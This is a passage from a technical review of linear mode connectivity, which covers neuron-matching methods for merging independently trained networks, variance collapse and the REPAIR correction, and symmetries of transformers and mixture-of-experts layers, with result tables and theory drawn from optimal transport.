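Weight matching is still common. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026), for example, used it to match 50 pairs of ResNet-20 networks at each of several widths. Later work has mostly tried to avoid fixing the order of neurons too early. Peña and colleagues (2023) allow fractional matches, in which a neuron is paired partly with several others, and adjust all layers together by gradient descent before settling on a definite order. Their method uses Sinkhorn's algorithm and can minimize either the distance between the weights or the loss at the midpoint. OT4P (2024) also searches by gradient descent, but through rotations instead of fractional matches.

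Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, match neurons layer by layer from input to output. At each layer they solve the usual assignment problem, but at first they use a blend of the resulting order and the softened table of scores. Over three rounds the blend becomes a definite order, which ordinary weight matching then refines. They tested this on neural radiance fields, small networks that each store a three-dimensional scene and can render it from any viewpoint. The table gives the image quality of the averaged network in decibels (higher is better), over eight scenes with one pair of seeds.

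| Matching method | Image quality |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| OT4P, best setting | 6.2 |
| Weight matching | 11.1 |
| Straight-through | 11.8 |
| Horioka and colleagues | 14.4 |
| Activation matching | 16.2 |

The new method took 6 seconds, compared with 154 for the weight-matching baseline. Activation matching still did best, and it is the only method that Horioka and colleagues class as using data. They class their straight-through baseline as using only weights, although the original straight-through method measures the loss on training data.

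They also ran an easier test, in which the second network was a shuffled copy of the first, so an exact match existed. Weight matching restored the order perfectly, and OT4P placed about 99% of the neurons correctly at its better settings. But OT4P failed on independently trained networks, which generally have no exact match, so success on this test is weak evidence that a method will work on them.

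Other additions correct the averaged network after matching. Averaging tends to make activations vary less from input to input, which degrades networks that use batch normalization, a step that rescales activations using stored statistics. REPAIR, a 2022 method by Jordan and colleagues, resets the activation statistics. Ainsworth and colleagues likewise recalculated the stored statistics for their ImageNet networks. A low barrier after such a correction is slightly weaker evidence than one without it, because part of each intermediate network has been refitted to data.

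### What a failed search shows

If any algorithm finds a reordering that removes the barrier, the two networks are linearly mode connected after reordering, at least on the data used to measure the loss. A suitable reordering may still exist even if an algorithm fails to find one. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that nearly all networks trained by SGD connect in this way, but their own search ran for several days and lowered barriers only modestly. Weight matching later removed the barriers between some larger networks in seconds. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

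Sharma and colleagues show directly that weight matching can miss reorderings that would lower the barrier. They trained two VGG-16 networks independently on CIFAR-10 and saved copies along the way. Weight matching failed on copies from before about the 80th pass through the data, but the order it found for the finished networks also removed most of the barrier between those early copies. After they deleted most of the networks' weights in stages, the order found for the full networks connected the sparse networks better than the order found by matching the sparse networks themselves.

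Proving that no reordering connects two networks requires checking every reordering, which is feasible for tiny networks. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks with two hidden layers of two neurons each, which have only four possible reorderings. Both networks classify a point as positive if its first coordinate is below zero and its second is above zero. One tests the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second layer, while the other does the reverse. Both are perfectly accurate, but no reordering connects them. This shows that unconnectable solutions exist, but Ainsworth and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the example doesn't show whether SGD finds such solutions.

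When matching fails on ordinary networks, the reason remains unclear. Ainsworth and colleagues found that barriers remained between narrow networks after matching, but could not tell whether the algorithms had missed a good order or the networks differed in some way that reordering cannot fix.

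## Interpolation after matching in perceptrons and convolutional networks

In 2021, Entezari, Sedghi, Saukh and Neyshabur conjectured that, in sufficiently wide networks, most of the solutions SGD finds lie in one basin once their neurons are suitably reordered. The different basins that independent runs seem to reach would then mostly be copies of a single basin, and the seed would determine which copy a run reaches.

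### The indirect test

Entezari and colleagues had no fast way to find good reorderings, so they tested the conjecture indirectly. They shuffled the neurons of one trained network in many random ways, then compared the barriers between the shuffled copies with the barriers between independent runs. If independent runs are in effect shuffled copies of one solution, the two sets of barriers should be similar. They found no difference between the two sets in a statistical test.

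Ainsworth and colleagues object that the same result could appear even if the conjecture were false. Shuffling a network's neurons is enough to produce a high barrier, as in the two-neuron networks for |x|, and a real difference between two solutions might produce one just as high. Similar barrier heights therefore don't show that any reordering would remove the barriers between independent runs.

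Entezari and colleagues also searched for reorderings directly, with some success on perceptrons, plain networks in which every neuron takes input from all the neurons in the previous layer. According to the summary in *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022), the barrier fell to nearly zero for very wide perceptrons trained on MNIST, but it rose sharply with depth and was large for networks of more than a few layers.

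### Results with better matching

Ainsworth and colleagues repeated the direct test with their faster matching methods. All three methods reduced the loss barrier to zero for perceptrons with three hidden layers of 512 neurons trained on MNIST. After weight matching, interpolating between two networks gave a lower test loss than either network had on its own. On CIFAR-10, matching also gave much better results than plain averaging.

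A lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers, because the loss also penalizes overconfidence. Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST perceptrons at once, with test losses between 0.111 and 0.153, and the merged network had a test loss of 0.073. But averaging also lost some of what the networks had learned. The merged network's test accuracy was 98.31%, slightly below the worst of the five (98.54%), and training accuracy fell from 100% to 99.52%.

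For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the result depended on width. On CIFAR-10, weight matching did not remove the barrier between two ResNet-20s or two VGG-16s of the usual width. The barrier shrank as Ainsworth and colleagues widened the networks, and it reached zero for ResNet-20s with 32 times the usual width. They say this was the first time anyone had connected two independently trained ResNets without a barrier. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier between two ResNet-50s of ordinary width by 67%, but a large barrier remained. They suspect that a network has to be wide relative to the difficulty of its data for matching to remove the barrier, and that wider networks would do better on ImageNet too.

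Matching can also work when the two networks are trained on different data. Ainsworth and colleagues trained one ResNet-20 on 80% of the CIFAR-100 images from half of the classes and 20% of those from the other half, and a second on the remaining images. After weight matching, interpolating between their weights gave a network with a lower test loss on all the classes than either original network, but not a higher accuracy. It also did worse than a single network trained on all the data.

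Git Re-Basin reports that its matching methods fail for narrow networks, networks early in training, VGG networks trained on MNIST, and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Many of ConvNeXt's filters each process a single channel (the convolutional counterpart of a neuron), which leaves few ways to reorder the channels.

### Solutions that no reordering connects

The conjecture concerns only solutions that SGD finds, and it would be false without this restriction. Ainsworth and colleagues show why with two small hand-built networks that test the same two coordinates in opposite orders. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. Multiplying out the weights shows that both networks compute the same function on this square, −relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂). They label a point positive when the result is zero or more.

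Averaging the two networks still fails under all four reorderings. Under two of them, the midpoint network labels every point negative, and under the other two, it labels a point positive whenever x₁ ≤ x₂. Either way, it misclassifies a quarter of the square. Reordering doesn't help because the networks perform the same computation in different layers, and a reordering can move neurons only within a layer.

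Ainsworth and colleagues say that the same trick would work inside larger networks. An architecture therefore allows solutions that no reordering can connect, so if trained networks do connect, something about the training must favour solutions that can be connected. They did not identify it, but the step size seems to matter. On MNIST perceptrons, their matching failed when the step size was too small with SGD or too large with Adam.

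Sharma and colleagues saw something similar with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Neither weight matching nor activation matching could connect independent runs trained with a peak step size of 0.001, but activation matching succeeded with a peak of 0.1 and no penalty on large weights. The failed searches suggest, but don't prove, that some training recipes lead to solutions that can't be connected.

### Collapsing activations in averaged networks

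Better matching did not explain why barriers rose so sharply with depth. Jordan and colleagues found that activations in the averaged networks varied less and less from input to input in the deeper layers. In a 35-layer perceptron, the last layers responded almost identically to every image, so the network couldn't tell the images apart.

The cause is easiest to see in the first layer. Suppose a neuron in one network has the value X₁ before its nonlinearity, and its matched partner in the other network has the value X₂. The corresponding neuron in the midpoint network has the value (X₁ + X₂)/2. If X₁ and X₂ vary equally strongly across inputs and have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

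Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ½(1 + r) · Var(X₁).

With perfectly matched neurons, r is 1 and averaging loses no variance. Jordan and colleagues found that r is typically about 0.4, so the average has 70% of the original variance. The calculation doesn't strictly apply to deeper layers, but if every layer lost 30%, about 3% would remain after ten layers. Jordan and colleagues measured losses of more than 90% by the last layers of VGG and ResNet-50 networks.

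Even the best-matched neurons respond only moderately alike, with a correlation of 0.4, so independent runs do not contain the same neurons in a different order.

REPAIR, the correction that Jordan and colleagues propose, rescales and shifts each neuron of the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two original networks. To do this, they insert temporary batch normalization layers, run about 5,000 training images through the network to collect statistics, and then absorb the adjustments into the weights. The matching does not change. The table shows test accuracy in percent for networks matched by activations.

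| Networks | Midpoint before correction | Midpoint after correction | Original networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1 | 56.5 | about 77 |
| ResNet-50 at double width, ImageNet | below 1 | 64.2 | about 77 |

The correction also removed most of the effect of depth. For VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, the barrier grew with depth before the correction but was small and nearly the same at every depth afterward. Much of the evidence that deep networks could not be connected therefore came from a side effect of averaging.

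Variance collapse also explains why two earlier results differed. Singh and Jaggi were left with a barrier of 16 percentage points between ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, while Ainsworth and colleagues reported none between wide ResNet-20 networks. Jordan and colleagues trace the difference to the published code, in which Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced batch normalization with layer normalization. Layer normalization rescales the activations for every input, which stops the loss of variance from building up. Batch normalization uses stored statistics after training, so it can't correct for the weaker signals.

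Jordan and colleagues compared layer normalization and batch normalization in ResNet-20 networks eight times the usual width. Before the correction, the midpoint network was 90.3% accurate with layer normalization and 32.3% accurate with batch normalization. The correction raised these accuracies to 93.2% and 94.4%, respectively.

They acknowledge that rescaling goes beyond the original conjecture, which involves only reordering and averaging. The corrected midpoint is no longer on the straight line between the two networks. But standard networks of practical width seem to need some such correction, and the ImageNet result of Ainsworth and colleagues also relied on one.

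### Very wide networks that need no matching

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged with little loss of accuracy without matching their neurons. A low barrier after matching therefore may not show that matched neurons do similar jobs. The table gives the drop in accuracy at the midpoint in percentage points, averaged over three pairs. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothes.

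| Network and dataset | Width multiplier | No matching | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 16 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The results varied too much between pairs to say that matching does harm, but it clearly wasn't needed. Shuffling the neurons at random before averaging also left the accuracy high.

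Their explanation is that very wide networks, trained with a strong penalty on large weights, use only a small share of their neurons. For example, network A might use only the first 50 neurons in each layer and network B only the last 50. Averaging halves all the weights, but A's neurons still pass signals only to A's neurons, and B's only to B's. The averaged network contains both originals side by side and adds their outputs, much as an ensemble does. Real networks come close to this. In the widest ones, the active neurons of two runs overlapped little, and applying one network's weights to the other's activations produced little response.

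The signals in such an average get weaker at every layer, which makes its predictions underconfident. Ito and colleagues therefore rescale the outputs by a factor estimated from a fifth of the test images before measuring the loss. Without rescaling, a loss barrier remains, although the accuracy holds up. Large barriers also returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 when they trained with a penalty on large weights that was 30 times weaker.

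This makes a low barrier between very wide networks weaker evidence of similar neurons, because two networks could share a basin in this way without having any neurons in common. It doesn't explain the results of Ainsworth and colleagues, whose networks performed badly when averaged without matching. But it means a low barrier after matching is evidence of similar neurons only if the barrier without matching is much higher.

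### Pairs, runs and groups

Connecting two networks is also a weaker result than what the conjecture suggests. For a set of networks, Sharma and colleagues distinguish three claims by how many connections a single reordering must produce.

- Weak connectivity means that for any two networks A and B in the set, some reordering of B connects it to A by a straight path of low loss. The reordering of B may be different for every partner.
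- Strong connectivity means that each network has one fixed reordering, and that any two of the reordered networks are connected.
- Simultaneous weak connectivity concerns two training runs. It means that one reordering connects the two networks at every stage of training, with each stage of one run compared to the same stage of the other.

A single basin requires strong connectivity, which successful matching of each pair doesn't guarantee. Suppose we match three networks, A, B and C, in pairs, and A's first neuron is matched with B's first, and B's first with C's first, but C's first with A's second. Each pair may have a low barrier after its own matching. But no ordering of the neurons in the three networks is consistent with all the matches, so there may be no way to bring all three networks into one basin.

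Even strong connectivity does not guarantee low loss throughout the region between the networks. With three networks, the loss can be low along every side of the triangle they form but high at its centre.

The formal version of Entezari and colleagues' conjecture claims more than strong connectivity. It requires each network to have a single reordering that connects it to every other network in the set, with those networks left in their original order. Since the set includes the network itself, a reordered copy of A would connect to both A and B. Any two runs would then be joined by two straight low-loss segments, even if their neurons had not been matched. Sharma and colleagues knew of no direct evidence for this. They think the informal statement of the conjecture is closer to what its proposers meant, and that it can be read as either the weak or the strong claim.

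Sharma and colleagues found evidence for simultaneous connectivity in two VGG-16 networks with layer normalization. The permutation that matched the finished networks also worked on their earlier checkpoints. Without matching, the finished networks had an error barrier of about 70 percentage points. With the same permutation applied at every stage, the barrier was between 3 and 8 points, which is much lower but still above the 2-point threshold of Frankle and colleagues.

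Sharma and colleagues started new runs from various points in the training of each original network, using new data orders. If the runs split off after about the fifth pass through the data, when the basin was already fixed, the reordering found for the original pair also connected the new networks. The reordering therefore reflects something about the basins, not just the two networks used to find it.

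Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence that matched neurons have similar roles. They pruned network A by repeatedly deleting the smallest 20% of its weights, resetting the rest to their values early in training, and training again. They then deleted the corresponding weights from the reordered network B, reset the rest in the same way, and retrained it. B regained its full accuracy with only about 7% of its weights left. Without the reordering, it did not regain full accuracy at any level of pruning they tried. The two trained networks therefore relied on many of the same connections, which a low barrier alone would not show.

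To look for strong connectivity, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, matched A and B separately to C, and measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. The barrier fell as the networks became wider, for both VGG-16 and ResNet-20, but it stayed much higher than when they matched A and B directly. The orderings found through C had little in common with those found by direct matching, and greater width did not make them more similar. They conjecture that strong connectivity holds for sufficiently wide networks, and that better matching algorithms might reveal it in narrower ones.

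The five MNIST perceptrons that Ainsworth and colleagues merged offer some support for the strong claim, because all five had to fit together for their average to reach 98.31% accuracy. However, MNIST is a very easy task. The very wide networks of Ito and colleagues suggest that the strong claim could also be true for a less interesting reason. If any two networks connect without reordering, then strong connectivity holds, and so does the formal conjecture. The networks would share a basin because they are wide enough not to interfere with each other when averaged.

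### Matching at initialization

If a reordering found at the end of training also works at earlier stages, researchers might be able to find it before training starts. The random initial weights would then already determine which neurons of two networks end up corresponding, but the evidence on this conflicts.

Benzing and colleagues reported in 2022 that a reordering found after training also connects the two networks at initialization. They also found that in small, fully connected networks, matching the initial weights lowered the barrier after training. Sharma and colleagues confirmed the first result, but in their larger networks, a reordering found at initialization did not lower the barrier after training.

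Network size may explain the difference. Frankle and colleagues found that the initial weights largely determine which basin a small, fully connected network ends in, but that this isn't true of larger networks. In the VGG-16 runs, reorderings found by weight matching got better at connecting the finished networks over the first few passes through the data. From about the tenth pass of 150, they worked about as well as a reordering found at the end. The layers nearest the input could be matched earliest.

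Matching can still fail when the basin is fixed early in training. In the VGG-16 runs with the very small step size, two networks that started from the same weights finished in the same basin, but matching failed to connect networks that started from different weights.

Early matching also fails partly because of the method. Early in training, weight matching found reorderings that brought the two networks' weights closer together than the reordering found late in training did, but these gave a higher barrier. The distance between weights is a poor guide to the barrier at that stage, probably because the weights that will matter most are still small. Ainsworth and colleagues had found no connectivity early in training and described it as emerging gradually. The later results suggest that a reordering that connects the networks exists from the start, but that weight matching can find it only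 after some training.

### Where the conjecture stands

There is good evidence for the weak claim in wide networks trained on small image datasets, but only suggestive evidence for the strong claim. The formal conjecture has been tested only on networks so wide that they need no matching.

The conjecture has not held on ImageNet, the hardest test among these experiments. After REPAIR, Jordan and colleagues still measured a barrier of 20.1 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 12.9 for a ResNet-50 twice as wide. Their widest ResNet-20 had a barrier of nearly zero on CIFAR-10, although its last layers were only as wide as those of the standard ResNet-50. Harder data therefore seems to require wider networks. If the required width keeps growing with the difficulty of the task, networks of the sizes people train might never be wide enough.

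The 2025 experiments do not settle this. Ito and colleagues used only MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the two CIFAR datasets because the effect they studied requires even wider networks than matching does, and they leave larger models to future work.

Independent runs of narrow networks have similar training dynamics, even though matching their neurons can't connect them. Ainsworth and colleagues lean towards the view that these runs are similar in a way that one-to-one matching can't capture. They suggest that a general linear transformation may relate each layer of one network to the same layer of another, so that a neuron in one corresponds to a weighted mixture of neurons in the other.

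## Transformers and symmetries beyond permutation

A transformer's weights can change in more ways than those of a perceptron or convolutional network without affecting the function the network computes. Perceptrons and convolutional networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which largely limits such changes to reordering the neurons. Large parts of a transformer have no such nonlinearity, so one weight matrix can mix the internal signals and the next can unmix them. Reordering neurons can't reverse this mixing, so two transformers that compute exactly the same function can have a high loss barrier between them even after the best possible reordering.

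Some linear transformations of a transformer are exact symmetries, so transformers are a good place to test Ainsworth and colleagues' suggestion that a linear transformation relates the layers of two trained networks.

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or small patches of an image, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, a small perceptron that processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream.

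### What cancels inside an attention head

Attention consists of several heads working side by side, and each head calculates how strongly every token should draw on every other. It multiplies token m's vector xₘ by a table of weights Q to get a query, and token n's vector xₙ by a table K to get a key. The score for the pair is their inner product,

score(m, n) = (xₘQ)(xₙK)ᵀ = xₘ QKᵀ xₙᵀ.

Let M be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, M⁻¹, undoes its effect. If we replace Q with QM and K with K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, the middle of the formula becomes QM M⁻¹Kᵀ. M and M⁻¹ cancel to leave QKᵀ, so every score stays the same even though Q and K have changed.

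In the simplest case, each query and key is a single number. Suppose network A has query weight Q = 2 and key weight K = 3, and network B has Q = −2 and K = −3. Both networks compute the same attention scores, because QK = 6 in each. Averaging their weights gives Q = 0 and K = 0, so every score is zero and the head attends equally to all tokens. Reordering the dimensions of the queries and keys can't prevent this, because they have only one dimension.

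The same is true of the rest of the head, where only the product of the value table V and the output table O affects what the head passes on. The layer adds the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter either. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, cite an earlier theorem that these are the only symmetries of a plain attention layer, apart from exceptional settings of the weights.

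### Rotating the residual stream

Every layer of a transformer reads from and writes to the residual stream, so any permutation of the stream's entries has to be the same throughout the network. Verma and Elbayad (2024) point out in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* that this leaves far fewer permutations to choose from than in a network where each layer can have its own.

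The residual stream can also be rotated. If all the weights that write to it apply a rotation, and all the weights that read from it apply the reverse rotation, the two cancel. The only obstacle is normalization, which rescales the vectors before or after each part of a layer. RMSNorm, a common version, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so RMSNorm divides the rotated vector by the same number as the original, and the rotations still cancel.

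GPT-2 and BERT use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries, and a rotation changes that average. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) handles this by moving the subtraction into the weights before the normalization and the learned scaling of each entry into the weights after it. This reduces LayerNorm to RMSNorm without changing the function the network computes.

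Feed-forward layers have less freedom because each of their neurons has its own nonlinearity. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, only reordering the neurons leaves the layer's output unchanged. With ReLU, one neuron can also be split into several whose contributions add up to the original's, as happened with two of the neurons when they swapped places in the |x| example.

### How position encodings limit the freedom

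Attention alone ignores word order, so transformers need to encode each token's position. Absolute encodings add a position vector to the token's vector before attention. This changes only the input to the head, so M still cancels.

Rotary encodings, which are common in recent language models, instead rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. The score then contains QRKᵀ, where R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The change of weights turns this into QMRM⁻¹Kᵀ, which equals QRKᵀ for every Q and K only if MR = RM at every distance.

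Tran and colleagues prove that M must then consist of separate 2 × 2 blocks, each of which rotates and rescales one pair of entries. For a head with 64 entries per query, M has 4,096 adjustable numbers with absolute encodings but only 64 with rotary ones. The freedom in V and O stays the same, since rotary encodings affect only queries and keys.

### Early attempts to match transformers

*Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues, 2023) merged independently trained Vision Transformers, which classify images. Averaging the weights of two models that were each about 92.3% accurate on CIFAR-10 produced a model that was 7.6% accurate. One-to-one matching raised this to 24.5%, and soft matching raised it to 60.9%. With five models the gap was much smaller, with one-to-one matching reaching 43.3% and soft matching 46.6%.

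They also merged two ImageNet models and trained the result further. It reached 75.8%, compared with 75.3% for the better original and 67.8% for a plain average that was also trained further. But further training can repair a poor merge, so this is weaker evidence that the two originals were alike.

Verma and Elbayad used only reorderings. They matched all ten pairs of five BERT models, which differed in initialization and data order, by their activations on about 100,000 sentences from books. For attention, they found the best pairing of neurons within every possible pair of heads, then used the resulting scores to pair the heads. Matching only the feed-forward neurons gave a barrier of 4.31. Matching the heads as well lowered it to 3.71, still far from zero.

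The barrier was 4.95 when Verma and Elbayad left the residual stream in its original order and at least 7.34 with every reordering they found. The matched neurons in the other parts of the model had an average correlation of no more than 0.3, compared with about 0.4 in the image classifiers of Jordan and colleagues. When Verma and Elbayad fine-tuned the BERT models on eight language tasks, matching lowered the barrier on six and raised it on two.

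### Low barriers between independent transformers

Theus and colleagues group the symmetries into four classes, each of which contains the one before it.

| Class | What it allows | Where it applies | How they fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reordering | Feed-forward neurons | By solving an assignment problem |
| Semi-permutation | Reordering, and splitting a unit into several that share its work | ReLU neurons, attention heads | By reordering the heads, without splitting them |
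| Orthogonal | Rotations and reflections | Residual stream | By a direct formula, with one matrix for the whole network |
| Invertible | Anything that another matrix can undo | Inside each head | They fit no matrix, and compare the products QKᵀ and VO instead |

Their version of weight matching chooses the rotation that brings B's residual-stream weights closest to A's and pairs heads and neurons that have similar weights. It repeats these steps, and in the CIFAR-10 tests the barrier stopped falling after about five rounds.

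Learned matching starts from this result and refines it on training data, much as the straight-through method does, but it adjusts the rotation as well as the reorderings. Each mixture it tests gives B 40% to 60% of the weight and uses only true reorderings and rotations of B. The table shows the loss barriers on test data.

| Method | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
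| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The rotation removes the low barrier that otherwise remains between the ViTs. Theus and colleagues say that nobody had previously found linear paths of low or zero loss between independently trained ViTs or GPT-2 models. For GPT-2, a barrier of 0.41 means that perplexity at the worst point on the line is about 1.5 times the value expected from the two ends. This is much better than plain averaging, but the two models are not linearly mode connected by a strict standard.

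Theus and colleagues trained small models. Their ViTs, trained from four seeds, had six layers, eight heads, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and about 3 million weights. They also trained two GPT-2-style models on BookCorpus, a collection of books. These had the same number of layers and heads, but a residual stream of 512 dimensions and about 45 million weights.

Theus and colleagues also matched ViTs of different widths, using a rotation that places the smaller model's 256-entry residual stream inside one of 512 entries. The loss still rose noticeably near the smaller model, but it stayed flat along a path closer to the larger model.

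### Retraining part of a network

Theus and colleagues don't fit the matrix M inside each head, which Tran and colleagues regard as a gap. Tran and colleagues' method, which requires no data, first pairs up the heads by comparing the products QKᵀ and VO, then searches for the M that brings each pair's tables closest together. With absolute encodings, the search starts from the best rotation and improves it by gradient descent. With rotary encodings, the search splits into a separate small problem for each 2 × 2 block.

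In most of their tests, they took a trained transformer, reset its first attention layer to random weights, and retrained only that layer from several seeds. For six-layer ViT and BERT-style models on two image datasets and two text datasets, matching cut the loss barrier to 7–12% of its value under plain averaging. Pairing the heads without fitting M left 62–91% of the barrier, so most of the mismatch was inside the heads. Results were similar for absolute and rotary position encodings.

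Larger models also connected in this test, including 12-layer ViTs on ImageNet-1k and 12-layer GPT-2 models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. However, these runs are not independent, because the retrained layers all sit inside the same frozen network and must produce signals that the same later layers can use. This largely fixes the coordinates of the residual stream in advance.

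When Tran and colleagues reset and retrained all the attention and feed-forward layers, the networks connected only on small datasets. Barriers remained on ImageNet-1k, WikiText-103 and two other text datasets, whichever seeds and head orders they tried. They suggest that the loss landscape becomes too complex as models and datasets grow. But their method matches heads and feed-forward neurons without rotating the residual stream, the step that brought the barrier to zero in Theus and colleagues' ViTs. A failed search also doesn't show that the networks can't be connected.

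Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* on a design common in large language models. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward layer with several, called experts, and a gate decides how much each expert contributes for each token. Reordering the experts, along with their gate weights, leaves the function unchanged. Adding the same amount to every expert's gate score also leaves it unchanged, but this doesn't affect the barrier, so only the order needs matching.

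They matched the experts by either their gate weights or their internal weights, then matched the neurons within each pair of experts. Of the 24 possible orders of four experts, the one they chose ranked between second and fifth best on average. On CIFAR-10, with one mixture-of-experts layer in ViTs of two to six layers, the average barrier was 4% to 11% of its value under plain averaging. Connectivity persisted when they replaced the feed-forward layers throughout the network. Here, too, they trained only the new layers, so all the other layers, including attention, were the same in every copy.

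### Does the extra freedom make matching too easy?

A residual stream with 512 entries can be reordered in a finite number of ways, but its rotations form a continuous family with about 131,000 free parameters. A search over rotations might therefore connect almost any two networks, and a low loss barrier would then be weak evidence that they are alike.

The objection holds if the transformation can change what network B computes. A transformation that turned B into a copy of A would remove the barrier whatever B had learned. Soft matching has a mild form of this problem. Imfeld and colleagues show that the query and key transformations cancel if both are the same reordering, but not if they are soft. Theus and colleagues also tried soft matching and found that it often improved the midpoint network but generally changed B's function. Making the search preserve B's function more closely tended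 to reduce the improvement.

An exact symmetry can't hide a difference in this way, because the transformed B produces the same output as the original B for every input. The table shows which methods have this property.

| Method | Changes to network B | Same function? | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Elbayad | Reordering | Yes | Activations |
| Imfeld and colleagues, soft matching | Partial matches | No | Weights or activations |
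| Theus and colleagues, weight matching | Reordering and rotation | Yes | Weights |
| Theus and colleagues, learned matching | Reordering and rotation | Yes | Training loss |
| Theus and colleagues, soft matching | Partial matches | Only roughly | Training loss |
| Tran and colleagues, attention | Reordering and invertible matrices | Yes | Weights |
| Tran and colleagues, mixture of experts | Reordering | Yes | Weights |

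Exactness only partly answers the objection. Network B has many equivalent versions, and a search guided by the loss could pick one that happens to average well with A. For instance, a rotation might move B's signals into directions that A hardly uses. The average would then contain both networks side by side, as with Ito and colleagues' very wide networks, which needed no matching.

The results of Theus and colleagues suggest that this is not the main explanation. Their weight matching never measures the loss, yet it removed 79% of the barrier on CIFAR-10, 72% on CIFAR-100 and 64% for GPT-2. Learned matching then left the order of the heads and neurons essentially unchanged and adjusted the rotation, mostly by less than 45 degrees. Starting from weight matching, it removed the remaining barrier within one or two passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, whereas without that start a barrier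 remained even after 15 passes, although learned matching could make exactly the same adjustments.

Running the same search on two models trained for unrelated tasks would be a more direct check. If the barrier fell just as far, the freedom of the search would explain the result. Theus and colleagues matched only models trained on the same task.

When a rotation aligns the residual streams of two models, their heads and feed-forward neurons still correspond one to one, but each entry of one model's residual stream corresponds to a linear combination of entries in the other's. Linear maps can relate the embedding spaces of different models in a similar way.

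### Distance from frontier models

The largest models in these studies have 12 layers and roughly 100 million weights. Barriers stayed high between Verma and Elbayad's BERT models, which are among the largest at about 110 million weights. The largest independently trained pair with a fairly low barrier is Theus and colleagues' GPT-2-style pair, with about 45 million weights each. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, nearly 4,000 times as many. Theus and colleagues used small language models because their computing resources were limited, and they say that larger, more recent models need to be tested next. Barriers remained on ImageNet-1k and WikiText-103 when Tran and colleagues retrained every layer, so the small-model results may not carry over to larger models.

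## Theory of when matched networks can be averaged

A low barrier between two matched networks can arise in more than one way. The paired neurons may compute nearly the same function, so that averaging them changes little. Alternatively, each network may have so many inactive neurons that the average has room for the active neurons of both. Only the first case is evidence that independent runs converge, because the second requires only spare capacity in each network.

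### Wide layers as large samples

The first proof covers untrained networks. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) consider two networks, each with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and independent random weights drawn from fixed ranges. If the hidden layers are wide enough, then with high probability the neurons of one network can be reordered so that there is almost no barrier between the two networks.

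To see why, we can treat each hidden neuron as a point whose coordinates are its weights. Both networks' points are drawn at random from the same distribution. If we divide the space into small boxes and the layer is very wide, each box holds almost the same number of points from each network, so we can pair nearly every neuron of A with a neuron of B from the same box. Averaging the pairs then moves each neuron only slightly.

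Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2024), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, extend this idea to trained networks. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one collection of points onto another at the lowest total cost, and matching neurons by their weights is a problem of this kind. Their theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of N neurons, whose output is an average of the neurons' contributions:

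f(x) = (1/N) [a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)].

Here wᵢ is the list of neuron i's incoming weights, aᵢ is its outgoing weight and σ is the nonlinearity. The theorem assumes that σ is bounded and never changes abruptly, which excludes ReLU, though Ferbach and colleagues say they can relax this condition. The inputs must also be bounded, the starting weights must be drawn independently from one bounded distribution, and both runs must train for the same time in sufficiently small steps.

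Under these assumptions, for any tolerance there is a width beyond which, with high probability, some reordering of B satisfies

|f(x; tA + (1 − t)B) − [t f(x; A) + (1 − t) f(x; B)]| ≤ tolerance

for every t from 0 to 1 and almost every input x. In words, mixing the weights has nearly the same effect as mixing the outputs. Squared error is convex, which means that the error of an average output never exceeds the average of the two errors, so the barrier nearly vanishes too.

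The proof relies on the fact that each neuron in a very wide network of this form supplies only 1/N of the output, so no single neuron has much influence on the others. Each neuron responds to the combined output of the whole layer, and the distribution of neurons changes over time according to an equation that doesn't depend on the seed. After training, the neurons of A and B are therefore two large samples from the same distribution, so we can pair them closely.

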